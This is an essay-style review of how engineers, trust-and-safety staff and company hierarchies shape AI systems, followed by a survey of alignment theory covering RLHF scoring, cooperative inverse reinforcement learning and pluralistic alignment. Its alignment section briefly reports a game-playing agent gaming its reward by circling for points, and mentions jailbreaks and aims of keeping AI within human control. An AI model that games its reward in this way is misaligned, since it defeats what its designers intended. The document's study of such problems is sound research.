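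Better handovers wouldn't reveal every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when someone uses the finished system. Every engineer could then check their own part and find nothing wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began or who could repair it.

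### How well Lipsky's idea fits engineers

Engineers make policy in Lipsky's sense when they decide how to carry out a vague instruction. They also take shortcuts under pressure. One of Orr and Davis's participants had only an afternoon and didn't want to spend a week improving something. But unlike a police officer, who can look at the driver she has stopped and let him off, an engineer writes one instruction for thousands of people he will never meet.

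*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) offers a closer fit, describing some large public agencies where computers had replaced the officials who used to decide individual cases, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Even this account may overstate engineers' influence. At the nonprofit, the director decided that the laboratory would automate the whole reporting process, and the staff worked out the details. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticizes Lipsky for paying too little attention to managers' discretion, and the same objection applies to any account of AI that looks only at engineers.

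The engineer who most resembled one of Lipsky's officials had seen the people her work would affect. A client asked her team for what it called "object tracking", and she looked through the videos it had supplied. They showed garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night. She realized that the software would report a worker on a break as doing nothing. Nobody on the team much wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who inspected the videos.

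### For and against discretion

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives the usual reasons for discretion: public policies have vague and conflicting goals, officials meet situations that nobody foresaw, and many people believe that a decision should respond to the individual's circumstances. The moderator who checked a user's history before interpreting "I'm a real woman" used context that a rule about wording could not take into account. Software has particular trouble with new situations. According to a theory by Alkhatib and Bernstein, summarized in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a person can reflect on a new case while deciding it, but an algorithm can only learn from it afterward, through new data.

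The main objection to discretion is inconsistency. Facebook's moderators in India faithfully applied a "feel bad" standard and removed pictures of kissing. The volunteers' standing affected their conclusions even though they belonged to the same community and had the same evidence. Discretion can also hide the use of power. The garment workers probably benefited from the team's quiet delay, but an engineer who disliked a project to help refugees could stall it in the same way, and the client wouldn't know whom to argue with.

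None of these studies measured whether discretion led to better decisions overall. The argument for discretion seems strongest when the person deciding can see the context and someone else can check the decision, as with FanBase's second opinions. It is weaker for technical choices, because the engineer usually knows nothing about the individuals affected and applies the same choice to all of them.

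### Delegating judgment to AI

Jigsaw used its research to develop Customizable Attributes, a tool in which people describe their community's rules in ordinary language and one of Google's Gemini models scores how well a comment fits them. The tool could replace some of a moderator's labeling, though someone still has to choose a threshold for the scores. Abonizio and colleagues ask whether such a model should follow the published rules or the rules as moderators apply them. A model given only the UFO server's written rules would presumably give low scores to many comments in the conflict channel.

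At a two-day workshop, nine moderators tried an early version with Jigsaw's staff. They liked being able to adjust the rules and see what changed, and some became less skeptical of AI. They mostly wanted help gathering context, such as a user's past posts and earlier warnings, and wanted to coach well-meaning members themselves. One moderator, from an area prone to natural disasters, was willing to hand over more in an emergency: "If it is overzealous that would be fine during a hurricane".

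Jigsaw later tested the tool with a large platform. Because of concerns about misuse, the tool went to professional trust-and-safety teams instead of volunteers, so the people who knew each community best did not use it. Jigsaw was also studying demand for its own product, which is a reason for some caution about the favorable reactions.

Similarly, an AI agent asked to build a conference summarizer would have to choose a format, and an engineer who checked only that the program worked might never notice that the agent had made a choice. The agent could easily list the alternatives, which would supply part of the record Wu wants, but it couldn't record a conversation in the director's office that nobody had told it about.

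## Who in the company can overrule whom

A judgment about values affects a product only if nobody with more power reverses it. The engineers who let the garment-factory project lapse got their way because no manager insisted on continuing it. More often, the person who notices a problem needs someone else to spend money or delay a release, and they can refuse.

Two interview studies follow such concerns up the hierarchy. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations in late 2019. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars, which showed how the field presents itself but not what happens in a launch meeting.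 They approached more than 150 people for interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Employees with bad experiences have more to tell a researcher but also more to lose, so it is hard to say which way the refusals skew the sample.

### How a concern travels upward

In an invented example, an analyst tests a speech-recognition feature three weeks before its release and finds that its error rate is twice as high for speakers of one dialect as for everyone else. To fix this, the company would have to pay for new recordings and wait two months.

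Raising the problem may not be part of the analyst's job. Of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official duties, and 14 worked on it alone. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but said that "more senior people" made the decisions and that the team and the managers had trouble communicating. Several others thought people listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. Managers might therefore consider a test result from a senior engineer but ignore the same result from a new analyst.

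The analyst would probably go next to the product manager, who controls the schedule and much of the budget. Most of the product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about were agreeable, and one former employee of a large company said that nobody was "antagonistic" but that there was pressure "to get this thing out". The product manager has to take the money for new recordings from the project unless the company has set some aside. The manager may also be unable to move the launch date, because executives set such dates partly to beat investors' expectations.

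If the product manager says no, the analyst can look for an executive to intervene. A former engineer who had worked on ethics said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". An executive who defended the team would make an enemy of a colleague and gain little. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director with no role in responsible AI. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because each team had its own standards and launch reviews, and problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company. But academics had criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been sincere, because a launch review will miss bias if it doesn't test for it.

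Product teams often made all of this harder by consulting responsible AI staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when changes cost the most. One staff member with a background in philosophy thought that earlier involvement would remove most of the anger. If somebody had asked about dialects before the company bought its first recordings, a broader set might have cost little extra. An early review is also the best time to suggest not using AI for a feature at all. Several participants had seen a case where they thought that was the right answer.

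People who can't order a change learn to persuade. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make "a better product". Another worked out who had the most influence on a team and made sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. One of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed sent screenshots of bad outputs to important colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

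That last question works because most of the organizations in the 2019 interviews acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. But this favors harms that would make a good news story. A feature that works somewhat worse for speakers of one dialect probably wouldn't make the news, even if it annoyed them every day for years.

### What the numbers reward

Many technology companies direct their teams toward a few headline measures, such as revenue or monthly users. They call these "North Star" metrics, and employees' promotions can depend on them. If speakers of a dialect are 5% of users, and the software gets 20% of their words wrong but only 10% of everyone else's, the overall error rate is 10.5%. Closing that gap completely would lower the overall rate to 10%, so a product manager with a target for overall accuracy would gain half a percentage point by accepting a two-month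 delay.

One trust-and-safety employee told Ali and colleagues that making ethics or fairness one of the North Star metrics "would have just changed everything". Several people were trying to define such a metric, and many found it inherently difficult. Ali and colleagues worry that the search took staff time away from practices likely to help. Some of the practitioners in the 2019 interviews thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none.

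The demand for numbers also puts the burden of proof on people who want to prevent harm. A doctoral student described an internship at a large company that made its money from users' engagement. His job was to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing some activity down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

This is a high standard. Suppose that slowing activity down would cost $1 million in lost advertising and might prevent a $20 million scandal. On money alone, the company should do it if it lowers the chance of the scandal by more than five percentage points. The intern would have had to predict the future to show this, so the platform stayed as it was. The calculation also leaves out harm to users that costs the company nothing. A company could instead ask the product team to show that the platform is safe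 as it is. The same lack of evidence would then favor slowing it down.

Employees who persist with a concern can put themselves at risk. The trust-and-safety employee who wanted a new North Star metric had left an earlier job because he expected to have to tell teams to "pull the plug" on a launch, with no protection if they blamed him. He is a white man, and many participants said the pressure was worse for people from marginalized groups. Many also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. The people most likely to notice that a product works badly for their own community may therefore risk the most by saying so.

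### Whom trust-and-safety staff protect

Trust-and-safety staff have more direct power than most responsible AI staff because they can remove posts and ban accounts. But they depend on other departments for almost everything else. One trust-and-safety worker recalled that when videos of Islamic State executions spread around 2014 and 2015, users uploaded new copies as fast as his team could delete them. The team had to ask engineers to build a tool to find all the copies. If the engineers had been too busy with a launch, the team could only have kept deleting videos one at a time.

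He was one of 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals interviewed for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) between June 2023 and July 2024. By far their most common reason for doing the work was to protect users. But they said they had heavy responsibility and limited autonomy, and that some colleagues saw them as a cost or an obstacle to new products. One participant said that India and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region had few senior leaders, and that even staff who worked late overlapped with the US for only three or four hours. Someone there who sees a rule misfire locally has to reach a decision-maker within those hours.

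Denyer Willis (2023), in *‘Trust and safety’*, argues that no state provides security for trade across the internet, so companies have built their own. He compares the result to the sociologist Max Weber's idea of the city as a "market-fortress", where protection makes trade possible. According to Shulruff and Menking, he interviewed 64 trust-and-safety professionals, observed a group drawn from several companies, and concluded that people in this work focus mainly on protecting their employers. Shulruff and Menking note that their own finding differs.

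The two findings may partly answer different questions, since Shulruff and Menking report why people do the work and Denyer Willis explains what it does for the company. A specialist who bans a scammer from an online marketplace protects both the buyers and the marketplace's income. Telling the two accounts apart would require cases in which protecting users costs the company money. One of Shulruff and Menking's participants came close to describing such a case. He had thought that he and his colleagues were "pushing society forward", then concluded that they did so only "as long as it benefited the business". His conclusion fits Denyer Willis's account of the company but doesn't cast doubt on his own motives.

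The samples probably matter as well. Shulruff and Menking found people at professional events and through referrals. Nearly three-quarters had at least ten years' experience, most were or had been managers or directors, and all but two still worked in trust and safety or a closely related area of technology. People who had come to see the job as protecting a company's income may have left it, or may not go to such events. The interviews were part of a project on the history of the field, one of the two researchers works for a nonprofit in it, and participants saw a draft of the paper. People would tend to describe their work favorably under these conditions, though a motive that so many of them volunteered is unlikely to be entirely insincere.

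*Making the case for "good" in a platform company* (Guarna, 2024), an ethnographic study that includes 30 interviews, may offer the best explanation. Guarna finds that trust-and-safety professionals constantly do "persuasive work". They often see their idea of good behavior as conflicting with growth or profit, so they present it to colleagues in terms of risk. The same employee could tell an interviewer that she wants to keep teenagers safe and tell a vice president that a feature exposes the company to lawsuits. A researcher who heard only the second conversation would reasonably conclude that she was protecting the company. Nobody has tested this by following the same people through both kinds of conversation.

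In *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, a discussion published by Tech Policy Press, the legal scholar Danielle Citron recalled that Del Harvey, who dealt with abuse at Twitter, asked her for help in 2009. Harvey wanted to know what to say "to people in charge" to show them what online stalking looked like and how harmful it was.

Staff who rely on arguments about risk to the company have little to say about a harm that poses no such risk. Someone who has learned which arguments work may also stop making the others. Her lack of authority would then affect users more than her motives.

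Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, started from the idea that people's trust in an institution depends partly on the staff who represent it, and asked whether trust-and-safety teams could build the public's trust in platforms this way. They concluded that the teams mostly can't, because they lack visibility, resources and authority. Their 19 interviewees ranged from moderators to executives and included some people who didn't work at platforms. Blackwell reached a similar conclusion from workshops with 33 people, ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. She argues that business incentives conflict with user safety and leave workers overburdened and isolated from their closest peers.

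These studies rely mostly on people who do safety work or study it. The executives who overruled them might say that they were weighing safety against free expression, or that they could fund only one of two safety projects. The director who never consulted the fairness team gives a rare account from the other side, but one interview is not enough to support a conclusion.

### Layoffs and reorganizations

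A company can also overrule a team without answering its arguments, by cutting its staff. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he immediately cut half its workforce, including nearly a third of the trust-and-safety team, according to Blackwell. The company also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell cites research in which the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled within weeks. Because the layoffs, reinstatements and change of owner came so close together, nobody can say how much of the increase the smaller team caused.

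Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* reports that Meta, Amazon and Alphabet followed with deep cuts to their own trust-and-safety teams. One of Shulruff and Menking's participants said that layoffs touched every department but that hers was "usually really gutted". She may be right, but Twitter's trust-and-safety team lost a smaller share of its people than the company as a whole. To show that companies singled out safety work, researchers would need to know what share of its jobs each department lost.

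Job insecurity affects the people who stay after layoffs. Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI platforms about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, insecurity, disturbing content, pressure at work and public misunderstanding together damaged people's well-being. Insecurity may also make people quieter at work, because those who fear the next round of cuts have a reason not to delay a launch. It can make them quieter with outsiders too. The Columbia Journalism Review article draws on six interviews with Black Americans in the field, and some people its author had already interviewed changed their minds about appearing in it.

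Even without layoffs, a reorganization can undo years of persuasion. The intern who had to prove that harm was expensive had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier colleagues had tried. Guarna attributes layoffs and reorganizations partly to executives who respond to shareholders or try to anticipate them. An advocate who relies on knowing the right product manager loses her influence when that manager moves. She would keep it under a new manager if a rule required her approval for every product.

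Weigl and Bodó report that many companies now give trust and safety a lower priority. It is less clear how far this has gone since January 2025, when Meta cut back its moderation and announced that it would move trust-and-safety teams from California to Texas. Shulruff and Menking finished their interviews six months before that, so their study doesn't cover these changes.

### Reviews that can stop a release

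Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted to give a veto over an AI system to people at many levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. They said nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so the idea's popularity among them is weak evidence of what companies would accept.

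If the analyst had a veto, the product manager would have to persuade her, instead of the reverse. She might then block too much, because people would blame her for a harmful product she let through, but hardly anyone would notice a useful one she delayed. A company could reduce this risk by having her explain each refusal in writing and letting a committee, but not the product team, reverse it. Her power would then be weaker than the veto the groups asked for.

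Some companies have begun to give advocates formal support, so they don't have to rely on personal persuasion alone. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading firms require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before using them. Other firms have set up steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments, and practitioners there report more support and a clearer mandate. As early as 2019, a few of the organizations Rakova and colleagues studied had internal review boards and a way to take concerns to management.

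But the same review finds that formal review boards remain rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Both findings can be true because a company can require a review without requiring anyone to act on it. If the reviewer writes that the software mishears the dialect's speakers and the team releases it on schedule, the team has still met the requirement. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure would include an auditor with only one ignored recommendation, so it doesn't show that companies ignore most recommendations.

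The trust-and-safety specialist Michael Ong, in *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work*, makes the more modest suggestion that companies assign someone to argue against important decisions or require several people to approve them. In the dialect example, an assigned critic could make sure the product manager heard about the error rate before the launch, while a second approver could refuse to approve the launch.

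Customer demand can sometimes win support for work when internal advocates can't. In two studies that Deng and colleagues cite, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once coworkers saw that customers wanted it. This helps only with values that customers ask for, and a call center buying the speech software may care more about the average error rate than about callers who speak one dialect.

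### What the law changes

An analyst who finds that a difference in error rates might break an anti-discrimination law can take it to the legal department, which a product manager will find harder to ignore than the analyst. Practitioners often appeal to the law in this way, and Deng and colleagues find it especially effective in organizations that already have strong legal and compliance departments. But a social scientist who had worked at two large companies told Ali and colleagues that unclear law and unsettled research made it hard to argue that a company had to do anything in particular.

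Studies of older laws disagree about whether vagueness helps. In work on corporate privacy that Rakova and colleagues discuss, Bamberger and Mulligan found that ambiguous rules made companies rely on the judgment of their own privacy professionals, which gave those professionals more autonomy and power. Edelman, by contrast, found that compliance with anti-discrimination law became detached from real reform, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in corporate privacy work.

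The effect of a vague law may depend on who interprets it inside the company. Bamberger and Mulligan recommended putting privacy on the board's agenda and building expertise into business units. A privacy officer with that kind of access can use a vague law to demand changes to a product, whereas a compliance department that only has to satisfy a regulator can use the same law to justify adding a form.

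The European Union's Digital Services Act has raised this question for trust and safety. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, by Citron and Waldman, draws on Citron's years of advising technology companies and Waldman's field research on how companies turn law into routines. Tech Policy Press reports in *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving* that they fear compliance will take over the work. Compliance professionals, they write, look for ways to satisfy the law rather than make a platform safer, and a growing number of vendors sell them the tools. A platform could promptly and accurately explain every removal to users and still be removing the wrong posts.

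Weigl and Bodó share the concern about "performative legal compliance", especially if companies also move the work offshore or automate it. Some of Shulruff and Menking's participants said that regulation, along with automation and outside vendors, was already reducing their teams' autonomy and their room for creative solutions. But a team without legal duties can lose its autonomy in the next round of layoffs. A duty that the company can't drop at least gives staff a claim on its budget, and they can use that money for more than paperwork if their managers let them.

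None of these studies compares the same teams before and after the act took effect, so it isn't yet clear which influence is stronger. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for fewer standard forms and instead require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. In the dialect example, the company would have to record the difference in error rates and its reasons for releasing the feature anyway. The product manager could still overrule the analyst, but a regulator could later ask the company to explain the decision.

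## What alignment theory takes human values to be

An analyst and a product manager can argue about an error rate without agreeing on what fairness is, but researchers who design training methods have to choose a target, and any target assumes something about what human values are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's choices show), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, and values (what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it).

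These targets can favor different answers to the same request. In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that her father keeps falling at home and asks whether she should move him into a nursing home. Answer A recommends the move, while answer B sets out the options and asks what her father wants. She asked for a recommendation, so her instructions favor A. If she would later regret a decision that her father hated, her informed preferences may favor B. Her father isn't using the chatbot, so some of the targets give his interests no weight unless she cares about them.

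### Preferences as a score

RLHF treats annotators' choices as evidence of what people value. Engineers usually fit the scoring model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

r(a) and r(b) are the scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first answer scores 2.2 higher, the probability is 90%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

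Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives exp(r(A) - r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator was unsure and had a 60% chance of picking A, or 60 firmly believe in direct advice and 40 firmly believe the father must have a say. Engineers could tell these cases apart by showing everyone the same pair twice. Unsure annotators would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while firm ones always would. But a standard scoring model is trained only on the answers and the choices, without the annotators' names. A chatbot that only maximized the score would then give answer A every time, even though 40 of the 100 annotators chose B.

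*Hidden Consensus* (2026) also raises the possibility that several answers to the same prompt are acceptable. All 100 annotators might be happy with either answer and pick one only because the form requires it, and the gap would still be 0.41.

The formula also uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a choice between two terrible answers can look the same as a choice between two good ones. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that Anthropic's researchers set out to make a model harmless but had it judge which of two answers was "less harmful". This standard accepts some harm as long as the other answer is worse. Developers can reduce the problem by including at least one harmless answer, such as a polite refusal.

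*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when annotators' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning something missing from the scoring model's data, such as an annotator's income. The paper proves that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. This rule reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them.

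Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 students each gain one point of benefit from the other material and 20 students each gain ten points from reading about the grant. The other material wins the comparisons 80 to 20, although information about the grant would do more good in total (200 points against 80).

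Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result. As a partial remedy, they proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, this method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. When they penalized answers with a wide range, the scoring model became much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But they count a person's own inconsistency as hidden context too, so a developer couldn't tell from a wide range alone whether annotators disagreed or were just unsure.

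People's choices can be a poor guide to their values, an objection that better statistics wouldn't answer. Gabriel points out that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, or want to control how others live. People also adapt their preferences to what they have, so a father whose family has ignored him for years may say he doesn't mind where he lives. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, partly for this reason.

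### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. A reward function, which gives every outcome a number, represents what the human wants. Both players receive this reward, but only the human knows the function. The robot begins with a range of guesses about it and narrows them by watching what the human does. Its goal of maximizing the human's reward stays the same while its beliefs about that reward change.

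Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning also inferred a reward from behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it for alignment. A robot that adopted the inferred reward might watch someone make coffee every morning and end up wanting coffee itself. The earlier methods also assumed that people act as if nobody is learning from them, but making coffee as quickly as possible is a bad way to teach someone to make it.

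In another of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences would learn only that she prefers paperclips. It would guess that she prefers them by a good deal and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.1 in the second.

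A chatbot that worked like this robot would have a reason to ask the woman about her father before recommending anything, because her reply could change which advice is best. This is an advantage over a model that gives whichever answer scored higher in training. But the robot needs an assumption about how behavior relates to reward. If the woman keeps putting off a call to the nursing home, she may want her father to stay where he is, or she may want him to move and dread making the call. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the original assumption that the human is rational and made larger versions of the game solvable, but they still assumed that the human knows the reward. This assumption fits someone who knows she wants paperclips better than someone who asks for advice because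 she can't decide.

### Following intentions and avoiding catastrophe

Other researchers try to make progress without settling what human values are, for example by building systems that do what their operators intend. This is harder than following instructions literally. Gabriel gives the example of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which an AI agent trained to maximize its score went around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Anyone watching would have known, without a theory of ethics, that the designers intended it to finish.

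A related aim is to avoid catastrophe. Burns and colleagues (2023), who studied using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, hoped to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to prevent the worst outcomes. They assumed they could do this without first solving "hard philosophical questions of human values". *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar plan called Superalignment, in which developers build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use large amounts of computing power to have it help align more capable systems.

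This approach is attractive because people who disagree about nursing homes can still agree that an AI system shouldn't escape human control. Researchers can work on preventing that now, and people can keep arguing about everything else afterward. If they had to agree on human values first, they might never start.

Gabriel's main objection is that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. A chatbot that followed intentions perfectly would help a daughter who wants her father out of the house so she can sell it. A fast system may also face choices that nobody has formed an intention about, and it may need a good grasp of people's values to understand what people mean. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes a similar case but accepts that learning to follow instructions and intentions may be an important stepping stone.

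Many supporters of the narrower aims could probably accept that description. The disagreement is about how long the question of values can wait. Postponing it may be reasonable for a research system that a few people operate under supervision. But a company that releases a chatbot to the public has to choose at once between answers like A and B, and the aim of avoiding catastrophe doesn't help it choose. The aim of following the user's intentions does help, but adopting it is itself a decision to put the daughter's wishes ahead of her father's.

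### Principles chosen by a fair procedure

Gabriel thinks people will keep disagreeing about morality even if somebody discovers the moral truth, because argument and evidence won't persuade everyone. Building one moral theory into powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it. He proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles, and discusses three possible methods.

The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. People widely accept rights against being harmed, but these rule out only certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance, but they have less support. A ban on violating human rights would stop the chatbot from helping to lock the father in his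 room, but it probably wouldn't determine whether the chatbot should give answer A or B.

Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

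The second procedure uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone who might turn out to be either the daughter or the father would have good reason to want the chatbot to ask about the father's wishes. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would probably choose safety, and more tentatively that they would choose human control and some priority for the worst off. But nobody can really choose without knowing who they are, so someone has to decide what people behind the veil would choose, and that person will probably find their own views reasonable.

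The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. Results from social choice theory show that any method of combining rankings must give up some reasonable-looking condition. Suppose three equal groups rank what a chatbot should put first. One ranks frankness, then caution, then neutrality. Another ranks caution, neutrality, frankness, and the last ranks neutrality, frankness, caution. Two-thirds of people then prefer frankness to caution, two-thirds caution to neutrality, and two-thirds neutrality to frankness, so whichever value is put first, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel also describes a more democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on general principles and the AI system doesn't have to continuously add up everyone's wishes.

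These procedures would give people a better reason to accept a principle than the fact that a company's staff liked it. But much of the practical work would remain, because a principle such as "respect older people's autonomy" could support answer B, or answer A if the father has already told his daughter to decide for him.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that researchers should stop treating preferences as the target. One of the ideas they criticize is that AI should maximize everyone's combined preferences. Its best-known support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard conditions of expected utility theory, so that a number (a utility) can represent how good each outcome is for that person. Suppose the AI system satisfies them too, and prefers one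 outcome to another whenever everybody does. If everyone also shares the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, using his own version of the veil of ignorance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that real preferences meet these conditions. The woman may find neither option better without thinking the two exactly equal. In that case, a slightly cheaper nursing home wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the options were tied. Giving each option a single score can't represent her position, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Her preferences may also change as she thinks about her reasons, such as loyalty, safety and her own exhaustion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues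 want AI systems to take account of such reasons. They accept a single score mainly for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price.

For anything broader, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the norms of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Developers ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and seldom which one they would personally like, so the choices are evidence about a standard. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

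They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, accepts that some choices are hard, and respects other people's values as well as the user's. Such an assistant would help the woman make an informed decision and leave it to her, which favors answer B. Developers write similar descriptions into behavior specifications. A system with a different role would need different norms. For example, a tool that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first would be useless if it only listed the options.

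The proposal describes annotators' work more accurately than the word "preferences" does, but it doesn't remove their disagreement. The 60 who picked answer A may also have been applying a norm, that a good assistant answers the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't definitively say what a good assistant is and that society will have to decide together, which leads back to Gabriel's search for a fair procedure.

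### What alignment papers say about values

Most alignment papers don't discuss these alternatives, according to an audit published in August 2026. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, and two of the researchers answered 13 questions about each paper. The table shows some of their results and how often pairs of annotators agreed on each question.

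| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Used preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Used utility maximization | 87% | 84.2% |
| Did not say whose values | 91% | 80.1% |
| Described values in a "thin" way | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

Utility maximization means treating what people want as a quantity and making it as large as possible. A "thin" account of a value uses it only to evaluate or calculate, while a "thick" one describes what it means in a particular society. For duty to parents, a thin account might be a score for each answer, and a thick one would explain who in a community is expected to care for an aging father and what people think of a daughter who pays someone else to do it.

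The results on thin and static values are weak. Smart and colleagues classed 66% of papers as thin, 3% as thick and the rest as unclear. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 53% of the time, roughly as often as the real annotators did. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 agreement figures they list average about 70%. The higher number may include answers that annotators changed after discussing them.

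The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers also affected the results. They began with four much-cited papers on learning from human preferences and training language assistants, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and worked down from the most cited. Papers that build on preference training will naturally use preferences, and Smart and colleagues find the figure for utility maximization unsurprising because RLHF involves it by design. This method couldn't have picked up the original paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which is older than all four starting papers. The audit is therefore good evidence about the most influential work on preference training up to 2024, but weaker evidence about alignment theory as a whole.

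The finding that 79% didn't define values is harder to explain away, because the researchers had discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. A paper about a faster way to fit a scoring model may not need to define values, but if its authors claim that the method aligns AI with human values, readers can reasonably ask which values and whose. Smart and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers didn't claim in their InstructGPT paper to have aligned the model with human values in general.

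### Pluralistic alignment

Research on disagreement between people is called pluralistic alignment, and much of it is too recent for the audit to cover. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works that were public by October 14, 2026, and sorts the field by three aims that earlier researchers had distinguished.

A model with "Overton" pluralism covers the range of views that people hold, so it would tell the woman why some families choose a nursing home and others don't. A "steerable" model follows a perspective that someone specifies. If she explained that her family considers it a duty to care for parents at home, it would base its advice on that. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If they were split 60 to 40, it would give answer A in 60% of conversations and answer B in the rest. This is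 useful for predicting survey results but is an odd way to advise one person, since the advice would depend on chance.

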